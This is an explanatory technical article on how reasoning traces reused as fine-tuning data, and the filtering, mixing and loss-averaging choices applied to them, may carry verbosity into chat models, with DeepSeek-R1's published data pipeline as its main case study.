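# How reasoning traces reused as training data carry verbosity into general chat

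## What reasoning traces are and how they become training data

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working that some large language models write before they answer a question. Developers collect these traces from one model and use them to train its next version, smaller models, and models meant for ordinary conversation. A trace for a competition maths problem can run to thousands of words, and models trained on such text may also become wordy in everyday chat, where users haven't asked to see the working.

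### Tokens, traces and final answers

A language model writes its response one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, about three quarters of an English word on average, and developers measure length in tokens. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and everything written so far, and the software picks one. The response ends when the software picks a special end marker or the response reaches a length limit. A model therefore learns length the same way it learns grammar or tone.

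A reasoning model's response has two parts: the trace, which contains its reasoning, and the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a common layout in which the model writes the trace between a pair of think tags and then writes the final answer for the user, which DeepSeek calls the summary. Many models also have a thinking-off mode, in which they answer without a trace. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open model, describes a switch that works turn by turn, so a user can skip the trace on a simple request to save time and money.

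### Two ways to train a model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example responses. *Aryabhata* (2025), which describes a maths model for an Indian entrance exam, gives the standard loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the example response and $y_t$ is its token number $t$. The loss is large when the model gives the example's next token a low probability, and training lowers the loss by raising that probability. This applies to everything in the example, including the working, the tone and the point at which the response stops. The formula has no term for whether a token was needed, so if a correct trace contains "wait, let me double-check", training pushes the model towards that phrase just as it pushes towards the step that solved the problem.

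Reinforcement learning with a verifier needs no example responses. The model writes its own, a program checks them, and training makes the ones that pass more likely. In the usual form, as *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines it, the reward is 1 if the extracted answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way, with an answer matcher for maths and test cases for code, plus a reward for using the tags correctly. For each question it sampled 16 responses and compared each one's reward $r_i$ with the group:

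$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and we ignore the tag reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response then gets roughly +1.7 and each wrong one roughly −0.6, so training raises the probability of the correct responses and lowers that of the wrong ones.

This tends to lengthen traces because the reward doesn't penalize length, and on hard problems, checking the work and trying another approach more often leads to the right answer. R1-Zero's average response length rose steadily during training, while its score on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek's count of reflective words such as "wait" and "verify" grew five- to sevenfold over the same run.

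### One problem through the loop

In a hypothetical example, a developer asks a verifier-trained model "What is the remainder when 7 to the power 100 is divided by 5?" and samples four responses. The known answer is 1.

- One spots that the remainders repeat every four powers and answers 1, in 150 tokens.
- Another does the same, tests the pattern on small cases, proves it a second way, and answers 1 after 900 tokens.
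- Another starts computing last digits, abandons that, restarts twice, and arrives at 1 after 2,500 tokens.
- The last miscounts the cycle and answers 2.

The verifier checks only the final number, so it fails the response that answered 2 and passes the other three. This is rejection sampling, which *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) defines as sampling several candidate solutions and retaining only those with correct final answers. The developer adds the three passing responses to a supervised dataset, along with those from many thousands of other questions, and fine-tunes a new model on it. For this question, the new model trains on responses that average about 1,180 tokens, although the developer could have kept only the shortest correct one, which used 150.

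Real pipelines look much like this. *Aryabhata* also drew four responses per question, and used the 31,470 questions with no correct response only for reinforcement learning. The supervised baseline in *LightReasoner* (2025) is simpler, with one attempt per problem and 4,000 to 7,000 problems left after the check. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning examples by rejection sampling for R1, the successor to R1-Zero.

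Traces can be filtered for more than correctness. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model that controls physical agents, also used a language model to score each trace for coherence and reject weak ones, with absence of repetition among the criteria. Such a filter could remove some of the padding in the 2,500-token response above, which an answer matcher alone cannot do because it checks only the final answer.

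### Where the traces go

Some developers feed the traces back into the same model line. DeepSeek took traces from a checkpoint partway through R1's reinforcement learning and fine-tuned the original base model on them. The *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* team similarly retrained a clean pre-training checkpoint on traces from its own reinforcement-learned model. Both teams then did more reinforcement learning, which may have changed any effect the traces had on response length. That effect is therefore hard to judge from the finished models.

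Distillation trains a different model, the student, on the traces. DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing Qwen and Llama models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the R1 dataset and ran no reinforcement learning on them afterwards. So if those students write long traces, the length came from the data or from the model they started as. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, write that distillation can encourage students to reproduce unnecessarily long traces and so partly inherit the teacher's inefficiency. They make this point as background, citing earlier work, and their own experiments test a way to make models depend less on a complete trace.

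A chat model may be trained on the traces or only on the final answers that follow them. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a thinking model and a chat model fine-tuned from the same checkpoint and data mix. The developers removed the traces only for the chat model, so it could pick up length only from the final answers. The A.X K2 team trained one model to respond both ways, with a control that selects the mode. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), each prompt in the training set has one response with a trace and one without, and the thinking responses contain about 13 times as many tokens. The team paired the responses because it had observed that long thinking examples can dominate joint training, and it wanted to prevent the model from writing a thinking-style response when the user has switched thinking off.

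### Three things that get called verbosity

People who complain that a model is verbose may mean quite different behaviours, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A reasoning trace can be long even when the question is easy. A model asked how many days there are in a week might generate 600 tokens about leap years, lunar calendars and whether the question is a trick before giving the one-word answer "Seven." Researchers call this overthinking. A crude way to measure it is to count tokens, and *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) starts from a definition based on generation length.

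In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed a finer measure, which divides the number of tokens a response uses up to its first correct answer by its total number of tokens. A response that never reaches a correct answer scores zero. Their best-known example is a response by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, when asked to add 2 and 3. It contained 13 separate solutions in 901 tokens, and the first correct answer came after 39, so the efficiency was 4.3%. On a set of elementary-school word problems, QwQ averaged 742 tokens and DeepSeek-R1 845, against 166 for Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model of about the same accuracy. The two reasoning models are old now, but the measure works on any model. It is somewhat harsh, since it counts all checking after a correct answer as waste and a model can't be certain in advance that its first attempt was right,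 although this objection is weak for a problem as simple as 2 plus 3.

A longer final answer is different from a longer trace. For example, someone who asks what to use instead of buttermilk may get an introduction, five options under headings, a comparison table and an offer to adapt the recipe, when "milk with a spoonful of lemon juice" would have been enough. Researchers measure the length of final answers by counting only the tokens after the trace on ordinary chat prompts and comparing the count with another model's on the same prompts. Comparing total output would be misleading, because most of a reasoning model's total may be text that the user never reads, whereas Llama's 166 tokens above are all visible, since it writes no separate trace. Token counts also don't distinguish padding from useful detail, so researchers need to judge the quality of the answers too. Some chat benchmarks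 adjust their scores for length for this reason.

The oddest of the three is reflection in a reply written without a trace. A user with thinking switched off asks whether Lisbon is west of Madrid and gets the reply, "Yes. Wait, let me check. Lisbon is at about 9 degrees west and Madrid at about 4, so yes, that's right." The reply is only a little too long, but it contains self-questioning that belongs in a trace. Researchers can measure this by counting marker phrases per response. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek counted ten words picked by three human experts, including "wait", "retry", "mistake", "but" and "however". That list works for comparing one model with itself over time. Because "but" and "however" are common in ordinary chat, a test there needs narrower phrases or a comparison model that never trained on traces.

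### The claim and its rivals

The hypothesis is that models learn to be verbose in chat when developers fine-tune them on long reasoning traces, or on the answers that came with those traces, and that they then write at length even where it doesn't help. The wordiness of recent models is not enough to establish this. It would be good evidence if two copies of one model were fine-tuned on the same questions, one with long traces and one with short, and then differed in how much they wrote on chat prompts.

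Reinforcement learning is the obvious alternative explanation for verbosity, since R1-Zero's responses grew longer without any supervised fine-tuning. Part of that growth may be an unintended effect of the loss function. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, can divide each response's contribution to the loss by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that a long wrong response then gets a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one, which favours length among wrong responses. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) accepts this mechanism but considers its effect under GRPO minor, and describes a related algorithm, GSPO, under which responses tend to get shorter. The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the reward, so it does not always make models verbose. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), which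 rewards a model for giving the reference answer a high probability, traces on tasks without a verifier shrank to 10 tokens and stayed there.

Reward models that favour long answers are probably the more serious rival explanation for verbose final answers. A reward model predicts which answer people would prefer, and developers use it where no verifier exists. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that training against such models raised the reward largely by making outputs longer, and that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the downstream improvement. Developers were not yet training chat models on R1-style traces, so answers can become long without them.

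In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one 4-billion-parameter base model with the same optimiser and number of prompts, varying only the prompts and the reward. None of the runs included supervised traces. Among the runs that used a reward model, those trained on more open-ended prompts produced longer responses to chat prompts. Not all of the extra length was padding, since the model trained on chat prompts scored 77.0% on a benchmark that discounts length and formatting, compared with 62.8% for the model trained on maths with a verifier.

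Reward models are trained on human raters' preferences. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that the responses people chose in preference data were generally longer than the ones they rejected, and that ten common reward models all scored detailed answers above concise ones. Some of this preference is reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that a thorough explanation is often better than a vague one, and that users sometimes ask for detail. To address the length bias, DeepSeek matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers when it trained R1's helpfulness reward model.

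Base models may already have encountered this kind of text during pre-training. DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that the web pages in its pre-training data included many answers written by OpenAI models, and that the maths and code content had exposed the base model to a good deal of reasoning text. To check that its method did not depend on this exposure, the company ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released before the first public reasoning model. Accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 22.3%, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Because the test measured accuracy, it does not show how much of a newer model's wordiness was present before fine-tuning.

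## How filtering and mixing change the length of training data

A base model may already have seen long reasoning in its pre-training data, but developers choose what goes into the fine-tuning dataset. They usually select examples by correctness and difficulty, not length. This still changes the average length, because long traces are wrong more often than short ones and hard questions get longer traces than easy ones.

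### Filtering the traces for one prompt

Suppose a model answers one prompt $x$ many times. Let $p(l \mid x)$ be the probability that a trace has length $l$, and $p(\text{correct} \mid l, x)$ the probability that a trace of that length ends in the right answer. If the developer keeps only the correct traces, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the lengths that remain:

$$p(l \mid x, \text{correct}) = \frac{p(l \mid x)\; p(\text{correct} \mid l, x)}{p(\text{correct} \mid x)}$$

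The denominator is the model's overall success rate on the prompt and is the same for every length. So traces of a given length become rarer in the dataset if they are wrong more often than average.

In a hypothetical example, half of a model's traces for a prompt have 2,000 tokens and are correct 80% of the time, and the other half have 8,000 tokens and are correct 40% of the time. Out of 100 traces, 40 short ones and 20 long ones pass a correctness filter, which lowers the average length from 5,000 tokens to 4,000.

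The change in the average also has a simple form. If $s$ is the success rate, then

$$\text{mean kept} - \text{mean drawn} = (1 - s)\,(\text{mean correct} - \text{mean wrong})$$

In the example, the share of correct traces $s$ is 0.6. Correct traces average 4,000 tokens and wrong ones 6,500, so keeping only the correct ones lowers the average by 0.4 × 2,500 = 1,000 tokens. The filter doesn't change the average for a prompt that the model always solves. For a given gap in length between correct and wrong traces, it lowers the average most for a prompt that the model rarely solves.

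Wrong responses can be much longer than correct ones. In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) drew ten responses to each of 150 maths problems from two of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On problems that a model got right only some of the time, its wrong responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger. If a model solves a problem half the time and its wrong responses are longer by that much, keeping only the correct ones would shorten the average trace by 2,700 to 3,000 tokens.

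*Re²* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, attributes the extra length of wrong responses to failed attempts in which the model tries to extend or patch a flawed beginning. Other wrong responses are long because the model gets stuck. Yi and colleagues print one from the 1.5-billion-parameter student, generated under a 16,000-token limit, which degenerates into strings of "Wait" and stray punctuation. Such responses never reach an answer, so they count as wrong, and a few of them can considerably widen the average length gap between wrong and correct responses.

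The gap also appears without these runaway responses. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) drew 20 responses per question from four reasoning models and excluded those still unfinished at 32,768 tokens. They sorted the questions into thirds by each model's success rate. On the middle third of their competition maths questions, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student averaged 10,900 tokens when right and 17,300 when wrong, and the other three models showed gaps of a similar size. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) also reports that wrong traces were longer on all three of its maths benchmarks.

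Hassid and colleagues also found an exception on the hardest third of GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, where correct traces were as long as wrong ones or slightly longer (8,300 tokens against 7,800 for the same student). A correctness filter would barely change the average length there. Perhaps a right answer to a multiple-choice question beyond the model's ability is often a guess, and a guess is about as likely to be right after a short trace as after a long one.

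The shortest traces aren't always the most accurate either. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) ranked ten responses to each question by length, using two 1.5-billion-parameter models and two maths datasets. In three of the four model-dataset combinations, accuracy rose up to the second- or fourth-shortest response and then fell. A correctness filter therefore removes some traces that stopped too early as well as many that went on too long.

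The gap in length between correct and incorrect responses varied a lot between datasets. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, DeepSeek's student averaged 667 tokens when right and 842 when wrong. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the averages were 2,907 and 6,521. These figures pool all the questions, so part of the gap comes from hard questions having both longer traces and more errors.

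### Which prompts stay in the dataset

A filter also changes the proportions of easy and hard prompts. In another invented example, a developer draws four responses to each of 100 easy prompts and 100 hard ones. The traces for the easy prompts all have 1,000 tokens and are all correct. The traces for the hard prompts all have 8,000 tokens, and a quarter of them are correct.

| Rule | Easy traces kept | Hard traces kept | Average length |
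|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 400 | 400 | 4,500 |
| Keep every correct trace | 400 | 100 | 2,400 |
| Keep one correct trace per prompt, redrawing until there is one | 100 | 100 | 4,500 |
| Drop prompts the model always solves, then keep every correct trace | 0 | 100 | 8,000 |

Every trace for a given prompt has the same length in this example, so the differences come entirely from the mix of prompts. Redrawing also matters because, with only four draws per prompt, about 68 of the 100 hard prompts would produce a correct trace, and keeping one correct trace per prompt would give an average of about 3,840 tokens instead of 4,500.

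Real traces show a similar pattern. In the maths data from Hassid and colleagues, correct traces from DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model averaged 4,900 tokens on the easiest third of questions and 14,400 on the hardest third. A developer who trained on correct traces from the hardest third instead of the easiest would nearly triple the average trace length, even though shorter traces were more often right within most questions.

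Keeping every correct trace can skew a dataset badly towards easy prompts. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined part of MetaMathQA, a dataset whose builders used rejection sampling with GPT-3.5 on the MATH training questions. The hardest of MATH's five levels had the most original questions, but 51.1% of them had no response in the dataset, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the examples.

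Tong and colleagues' remedy was to sample hard prompts more often. One version samples until every prompt has 40 correct responses. The other, Prop2Diff, makes the number of correct responses proportional to the model's failure rate, up to 192, with at least one for each prompt. On the invented prompts above, Prop2Diff would keep 144 traces for each hard prompt and one for each easy prompt, and the average trace would be about 7,950 tokens long. They capped responses at 2,048 tokens, which limited how much length the rule could add to their data. It could add far more with a model that writes 14,000 tokens on a hard problem.

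Developers still use rules of this kind. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes taking 2 samples per problem in the first round, then 10 and later 100 for harder problems. For its customer-service conversations, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) simulated each scenario 16 times, kept the successful runs, and dropped scenarios in which all 16 succeeded or all 16 failed. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of coding models, describes removing samples that other open models solved too easily. All three rules favour harder material, so they probably lengthen the data if length rises with difficulty in these domains as it does in maths.

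A plain correctness filter shortens the average trace, especially when each problem has only one trace, because discarding an incorrect trace also discards the problem. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 1,000 challenging problems, and only 421 traces passed a correctness check. The check disproportionately removed long, exploratory traces on difficult problems.

### Keeping the shortest correct trace

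Some developers do select on length directly. Let $F(l)$ be the share of correct traces for a prompt that have at most $l$ tokens. If the developer has $m$ independent correct traces and keeps the shortest, that trace is longer than $l$ only when all $m$ are:

$$P(\min > l) = (1 - F(l))^m$$

In the first invented example, two thirds of the correct traces had 2,000 tokens and one third had 8,000. With two correct traces, the chance that both are long is 1 in 9, so the shorter one averages about 2,670 tokens. With four, the chance that all are long is 1 in 81, and the shortest averages about 2,070. A developer who kept the longest of the four would get about 6,810 tokens on average, more than three times as many for the same question and answer.

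Most of the reduction comes from the first few draws. The shorter of two correct traces has a median length at the 29th percentile of all correct traces. For the shortest of four, the median is at the 16th percentile, and for the shortest of eight, it is at the 8th.

Real traces vary enough in length for filtering by length to matter. For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student on competition maths, Hassid and colleagues report averages of 5,791 tokens for the shortest of 20 responses, 11,218 for a random one and 19,233 for the longest. They chose responses without checking correctness, and the shortest were still right most often (60.0%, against 55.5% for random ones and 37.8% for the longest).

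The number of correct traces, $m$, depends on the prompt's difficulty. With four draws, a prompt that the model always solves gives four correct traces to choose from, while a prompt that it solves a quarter of the time gives one on average, so there is usually no choice. Keeping the shortest correct trace therefore shortens the data mainly on easy prompts. This is useful because overthinking is worst on those prompts, but the dataset can still be full of very long traces on hard problems.

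*Nemotron 3 Super* uses a version of the rule that doesn't require a known answer. For questions about long documents, the team generated eight traces, grouped them by answer, and kept the shortest trace from the largest group. One risk of any such rule is keeping a very short trace that reached the right answer by luck or with steps missing.

### What a length limit removes

A training run has a maximum sequence length, and developers have to drop or truncate anything longer. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) applied a limit of 8,192 tokens to a dataset of English chat conversations with reasoning traces, and dropped 9,158 of 545,416 records. The dropped records were only 1.7% of the total, but they contained at least 75 million tokens, including prompts, because each was over the limit. The remaining records averaged about 1,690 tokens of training text.

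The same limit would remove much more on hard maths, because correct traces there average 14,400 tokens. A length limit can also exclude a whole class of problems. *SimCT* (2026), a paper on distillation between models that split text into tokens differently, leaves MATH's hardest level out of its training data, partly because the solutions often exceed the context budget. In the table above, a limit of 4,000 tokens would remove every hard trace, and the remaining traces would average 1,000 tokens under any rule that kept the easy prompts.

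If a trace is cut at the limit instead of dropped, the student trains on the first 8,192 tokens but not on the end of the reasoning, the final answer or the end marker. It could then learn how to start a long trace without learning how to finish one.

Developers usually also limit response length during sampling. A response that reaches this limit has no final answer, so the verifier rejects it, even if the model would have answered correctly with more tokens. Su and colleagues set their limit at about 8,000 tokens. Wrong MATH responses averaged 6,521 tokens, so many of them probably reached it. In the selection formula, $p(\text{correct} \mid l, x)$ drops to zero at the limit. A developer who raises the limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens therefore lets longer correct traces into the dataset without changing any other rule.

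### Shares of tokens and shares of the loss

Long traces take up more of a mixed dataset than their number suggests. If domain $d$ has $n_d$ examples with an average of $\bar l_d$ tokens, its share of the training tokens is

$$\text{share}_d = \frac{n_d \bar l_d}{\sum_k n_k \bar l_k}$$

In a hypothetical mix of 100,000 maths examples of 8,000 tokens each and 900,000 chat examples of 400 tokens each, maths makes up 10% of the examples but 69% of the tokens.

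In real mixes, the token imbalance between examples with and without reasoning traces depends on how long the responses would be without the traces. The Laguna developers used two sets of coding examples, one with reasoning and one without, with the same number of samples and similar sources. The set with reasoning took up about 45% of the tokens and the other about 30%, a ratio of 1.5, presumably because sessions in which a model edits and runs code are long even without reasoning. In A.X K2's paired data, thinking responses had about 13 times as many tokens as the others, so the thinking half of the responses would account for about 93% of the tokens.

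Whether these shares matter depends on how the developer averages the loss. Let $e_{c,t}$ be the loss on token $t$ of response $c$, $n_c$ the number of tokens in that response, and $N$ the number of responses in a batch. *Nemotron 3 Super* uses both of the common averages, one over tokens and one over samples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_c \sum_t e_{c,t}}{\sum_c n_c} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sample}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_t e_{c,t}$$

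The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example with a 5-token response whose total loss is 14 and a 10-token response whose total loss is 19. The average over tokens is 33/15 = 2.2. The average over samples is (2.8 + 1.9)/2 = 2.35, which is closer than the token average to the short response's 2.8 because each response counts equally.

For the mix of maths and chat, averaging over tokens gives maths 69% of the weight in the loss, and averaging over samples gives it 10%. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026) describes a compromise, used for a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. Its developers weighted each token by the inverse square root of the number of masked tokens in its sample, because their samples differed in length by up to a factor of a hundred. In their view, averaging over tokens lets long samples dominate training,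 while averaging over samples encourages brevity. The equivalent rule for the maths and chat mix would give maths about 33% of the weight.

NVIDIA's team ran into the domination problem when its model did markedly worse on tasks with a long input and a short output after a single stage of fine-tuning. The team then trained with the token average first and switched to the sample average in a second stage, which restored performance on those tasks while keeping the reasoning ability. The second stage also used longer sequences, additional long-context data and a smaller batch, so the change of loss may not explain all of the improvement. Performance on tasks that call for short outputs also isn't a direct measure of wordiness.

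*LongWriter* (2024), which trained models to produce texts of over 10,000 words, reports that averaging the loss over samples gave each token in long outputs too little weight and made the models worse at writing them. It averaged the loss over tokens instead.

In reinforcement learning, averaging the loss within each response before averaging across responses can make responses longer. Under GRPO, this gives each token in a long bad response only a weak penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a reinforcement learning system for long reasoning, reports an unhealthy increase in response length from this effect. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning doesn't penalise responses, so this mechanism doesn't apply to it.

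A domain's share of the tokens is also an imperfect guide to what a model learns about stopping, because every complete response has one end marker, whatever its length. In the mix of maths and chat, 90% of the end markers come from chat replies even though 69% of the tokens come from maths. Averaging over samples favours the chat markers further, since it gives the marker of a 400-token reply 20 times the weight of the marker of an 8,000-token trace. This is probably part of why that average encourages brevity.

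### Prompts unlike the training data

These formulas describe the training data, and a model trained on that data won't necessarily match its average length. The model can learn to give long answers to one kind of prompt and short answers to another. A student that learned this perfectly from the mix above would write 8,000 tokens on a maths problem and 400 in chat. Raising the share of maths examples from 10% to 90% would not lengthen its chat replies.

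The training data doesn't determine how long a student model's responses will be on prompts that resemble nothing in it. If a developer has dropped every question that the model always solves, the student may never have seen a short trace for an easy question. When asked how many days there are in a week, it could write as much as it learned to write for maths problems, or as much as it would have written before fine-tuning.

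Training data that shortens a model's maths traces can lengthen its output on another kind of task. Fan and colleagues trained four reasoning models to reason more briefly, using the same 1,000 problems and the same method for deciding how much of each trace to keep. On maths benchmarks, all four models used 27% to 35% fewer tokens on average. On a coding benchmark, one model used 24% fewer tokens, but the other three used 17% to 41% more.

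## What DeepSeek-R1's data pipeline filtered and kept

DeepSeek-R1 is a good case for checking these calculations against real data because DeepSeek published the number of samples in each domain and their average length. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) outlines how the company built the dataset. The supplement to the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), adds the lengths, the prompts and some sample training examples. DeepSeek added details about its training data in response to peer reviewers, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025).

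DeepSeek first fine-tuned its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on a few thousand traces it calls cold-start data, then ran reinforcement learning with verifiers. It sampled about 600,000 correct traces from the resulting checkpoint and added about 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing and translation. It then went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on all 800,000 samples, and ran a second round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek doesn't report including the cold-start traces in the larger dataset. If it left them out, they could affect the length of R1's responses only through the checkpoint that generated the 600,000 traces.

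### The cold-start traces

For the cold-start data, DeepSeek used R1-Zero, the model it had trained without any example responses, to generate several responses to each of thousands of prompts. It kept responses with a correct final answer and a readable format, using rules that detect repetition and mixed languages. The repetition rule probably removed some very long traces in which the model got stuck repeating itself, but a trace that checked the same result three times in different words would have passed.

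For code, DeepSeek collected 7,655 competition problems from Codeforces and AtCoder. The sites don't publish their test cases, so DeepSeek had an older model write new ones. DeepSeek discarded tests that correct programs failed and selected tests that caught faulty programs. These tests check whether a program works and how fast it runs, so a program can pass them regardless of how long the reasoning behind it was.

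DeepSeek then had human annotators rewrite some of the traces in a more conversational style. A language model rewrote further traces in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek preferred first-person traces that start by understanding the problem, then reason in detail with reflection and verification. It chose this style mainly because it thought users found such reasoning more intuitive and engaging.

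The rewriting makes it harder to tell where phrases like "wait, let me check" come from. Reinforcement learning had already made R1-Zero more reflective, but it tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I". According to the supplement, R1's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". A chat model that learns self-questioning from R1's traces may therefore be copying a style that people chose, as well as habits that a verifier rewarded.

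DeepSeek also replaced R1-Zero's final answers, which gave only the result. It had DeepSeek-V3, its conventional chat model, turn each trace into a clear solution that showed the key steps. It told V3 to be "clean and concise" and to add no reasoning of its own. The request for concision applied only to the final answer, not to the trace. The new answers must still have been longer than R1-Zero's, because they included the key steps.

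### Short traces for small sums

DeepSeek had V3 write the responses to simple maths problems, such as "1 + 1 = ?", to keep them concise. The prompt included two examples for V3 to imitate.

In one example, the question is 5 + 4, and the trace takes 32 words to start at 5, add 4 and reach 9. The final answer is about as long, because it restates the question, does the addition in two labelled steps, displays the equation and puts the 9 in a box. In the other example, for 1 + 2, the final answer begins with a cheerful offer to solve the problem step by step. A model that learned from these examples would think briefly about a small sum but still give a longer answer than necessary.

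DeepSeek reports that the finished R1 tends to use fewer than 100 tokens on "1 + 1 = ?", far below the 901 that QwQ-32B-Preview spent on 2 plus 3. But DeepSeek had named this question as an example of those for which it wrote short traces, so the result is weak evidence that R1 recognises easy questions in general. R1 averaged 845 tokens on elementary-school word problems, so the brevity probably did not extend very far. DeepSeek doesn't report how many short traces it wrote.

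### What the filter removed

For the larger dataset, DeepSeek again sampled several responses to each prompt and kept only correct ones. It doesn't report how many it sampled per prompt, or whether it kept all the correct ones or a fixed number, so readers can't tell how far the selection favoured easy or hard prompts.

Some prompts had reference answers that a simple rule couldn't check, so DeepSeek used V3 to compare each response with the reference and label it correct or incorrect. The instructions for this check cover errors and omissions but not length, although DeepSeek did ask for concise answers in the judging prompt behind its reward model.

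DeepSeek then removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs and code blocks, because the checkpoint's output was sometimes chaotic and hard to read. Both versions of the paper describe this filter in the same words.

DeepSeek-R1's filter on long paragraphs did not limit the length of the whole trace. A 10,000-token trace in short paragraphs would pass, while a 500-token trace written as one block might not. Readability was the only reason DeepSeek gave, and the other features it filtered out, mixed languages and code blocks, are also matters of presentation. The maths example in the supplement fits this reading. Its trace has about 50 short paragraphs, many a single line of algebra. It contains "wait" four times and goes back over its main formula in five numbered points before using it.

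DeepSeek reports no limit on the total length of a trace other than the training context of 32,768 tokens. It had capped responses at the same length during the first round of reinforcement learning. The average maths sample had 6,094 tokens, less than a fifth of that limit.

The filter may still have shortened the data indirectly, because a longer trace has more chances to break one of the rules. Suppose that a share $q$ of all paragraphs are too long and that they occur independently of one another. A trace with $k$ paragraphs then passes with probability

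$$P(\text{pass}) = (1 - q)^k$$

If each paragraph independently has a 1% chance of being too long, a trace with 20 paragraphs passes the filter 82% of the time and one with 200 paragraphs passes only 13% of the time. The filter's actual bias against long traces was probably weaker, since long paragraphs are likely to cluster in certain traces. The DeepSeek-R1 paper gives neither the threshold for a long paragraph nor the number of traces removed, so readers can't calculate the size of this bias.

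The rule against code blocks seems to have applied only to formatting within the trace, which would explain why a quarter of the dataset's samples are still about code. In the printed coding example, the trace includes draft functions as plain text, and the final answer puts the program in a formatted block.

Measuring how the filter affected the length of R1's responses would require a version trained on the unfiltered traces, and DeepSeek reports none. It did run this kind of comparison for language mixing, training a 7-billion-parameter distilled model by reinforcement learning with and without a reward for keeping to one language. The checkpoint that supplied the traces solved 30.4% of the hard problems on a coding benchmark, and the base model fine-tuned on the 800,000 samples solved 33.2%. DeepSeek doesn't give response lengths for these results, so the scores don't show whether the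 fine-tuning made the model wordier.

### What the dataset contained

The supplement gives the number of samples and their average length in each domain. The shares in the table below follow from those figures.

| Domain | Samples | Average tokens | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49% | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26% | 36% |
| STEM | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% | 1% |
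| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22% | 6% |
| All | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% | 100% |

General data covers creative writing, open-ended questions, role-playing and similar requests. It makes up 22% of the samples but only about 6% of the tokens (252 million of 4.3 billion). Maths and code together account for 92% of the tokens.

The general data's weight in training would have been about 6% if DeepSeek averaged the loss over tokens, or about 22% if it averaged over samples, but DeepSeek doesn't report which it did. Either way, more than a fifth of the end markers came from general samples.

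The table's averages don't separate traces from final answers, so they don't show how long the visible replies were. The table's four reasoning domains also add up to about 627,000 samples, while the text gives a round figure of 600,000. This is possibly because DeepSeek counts program repair and web development as code in the table but lists them under non-reasoning data in the text.

Nearly all the samples consist of one question and one response. DeepSeek warns that this may limit R1 in longer conversations. The samples therefore also include few of the brief replies to follow-up questions that are common in everyday chat.

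The coding example in the supplement shows that an easy task could come with a lot of text. The task is a beginner's exercise in writing a Python class that stores words and looks up their definitions. The trace is roughly 400 words long and changes course three times with "Wait", once to consider empty strings, which the exercise doesn't mention. The final answer describes the approach in four points, gives the code, and then explains the same design in three more points. DeepSeek chose to print this example, so it may not be typical. But it should pass both a correctness check and a filter for mixed languages, long paragraphs and code blocks.

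### Traces for everyday requests

For the general samples, which are the most relevant to chat, DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data, covering writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. For some of these tasks, it prompted V3 to write a trace before answering. Human annotators, rather than a verifier, checked the accuracy of the outputs.

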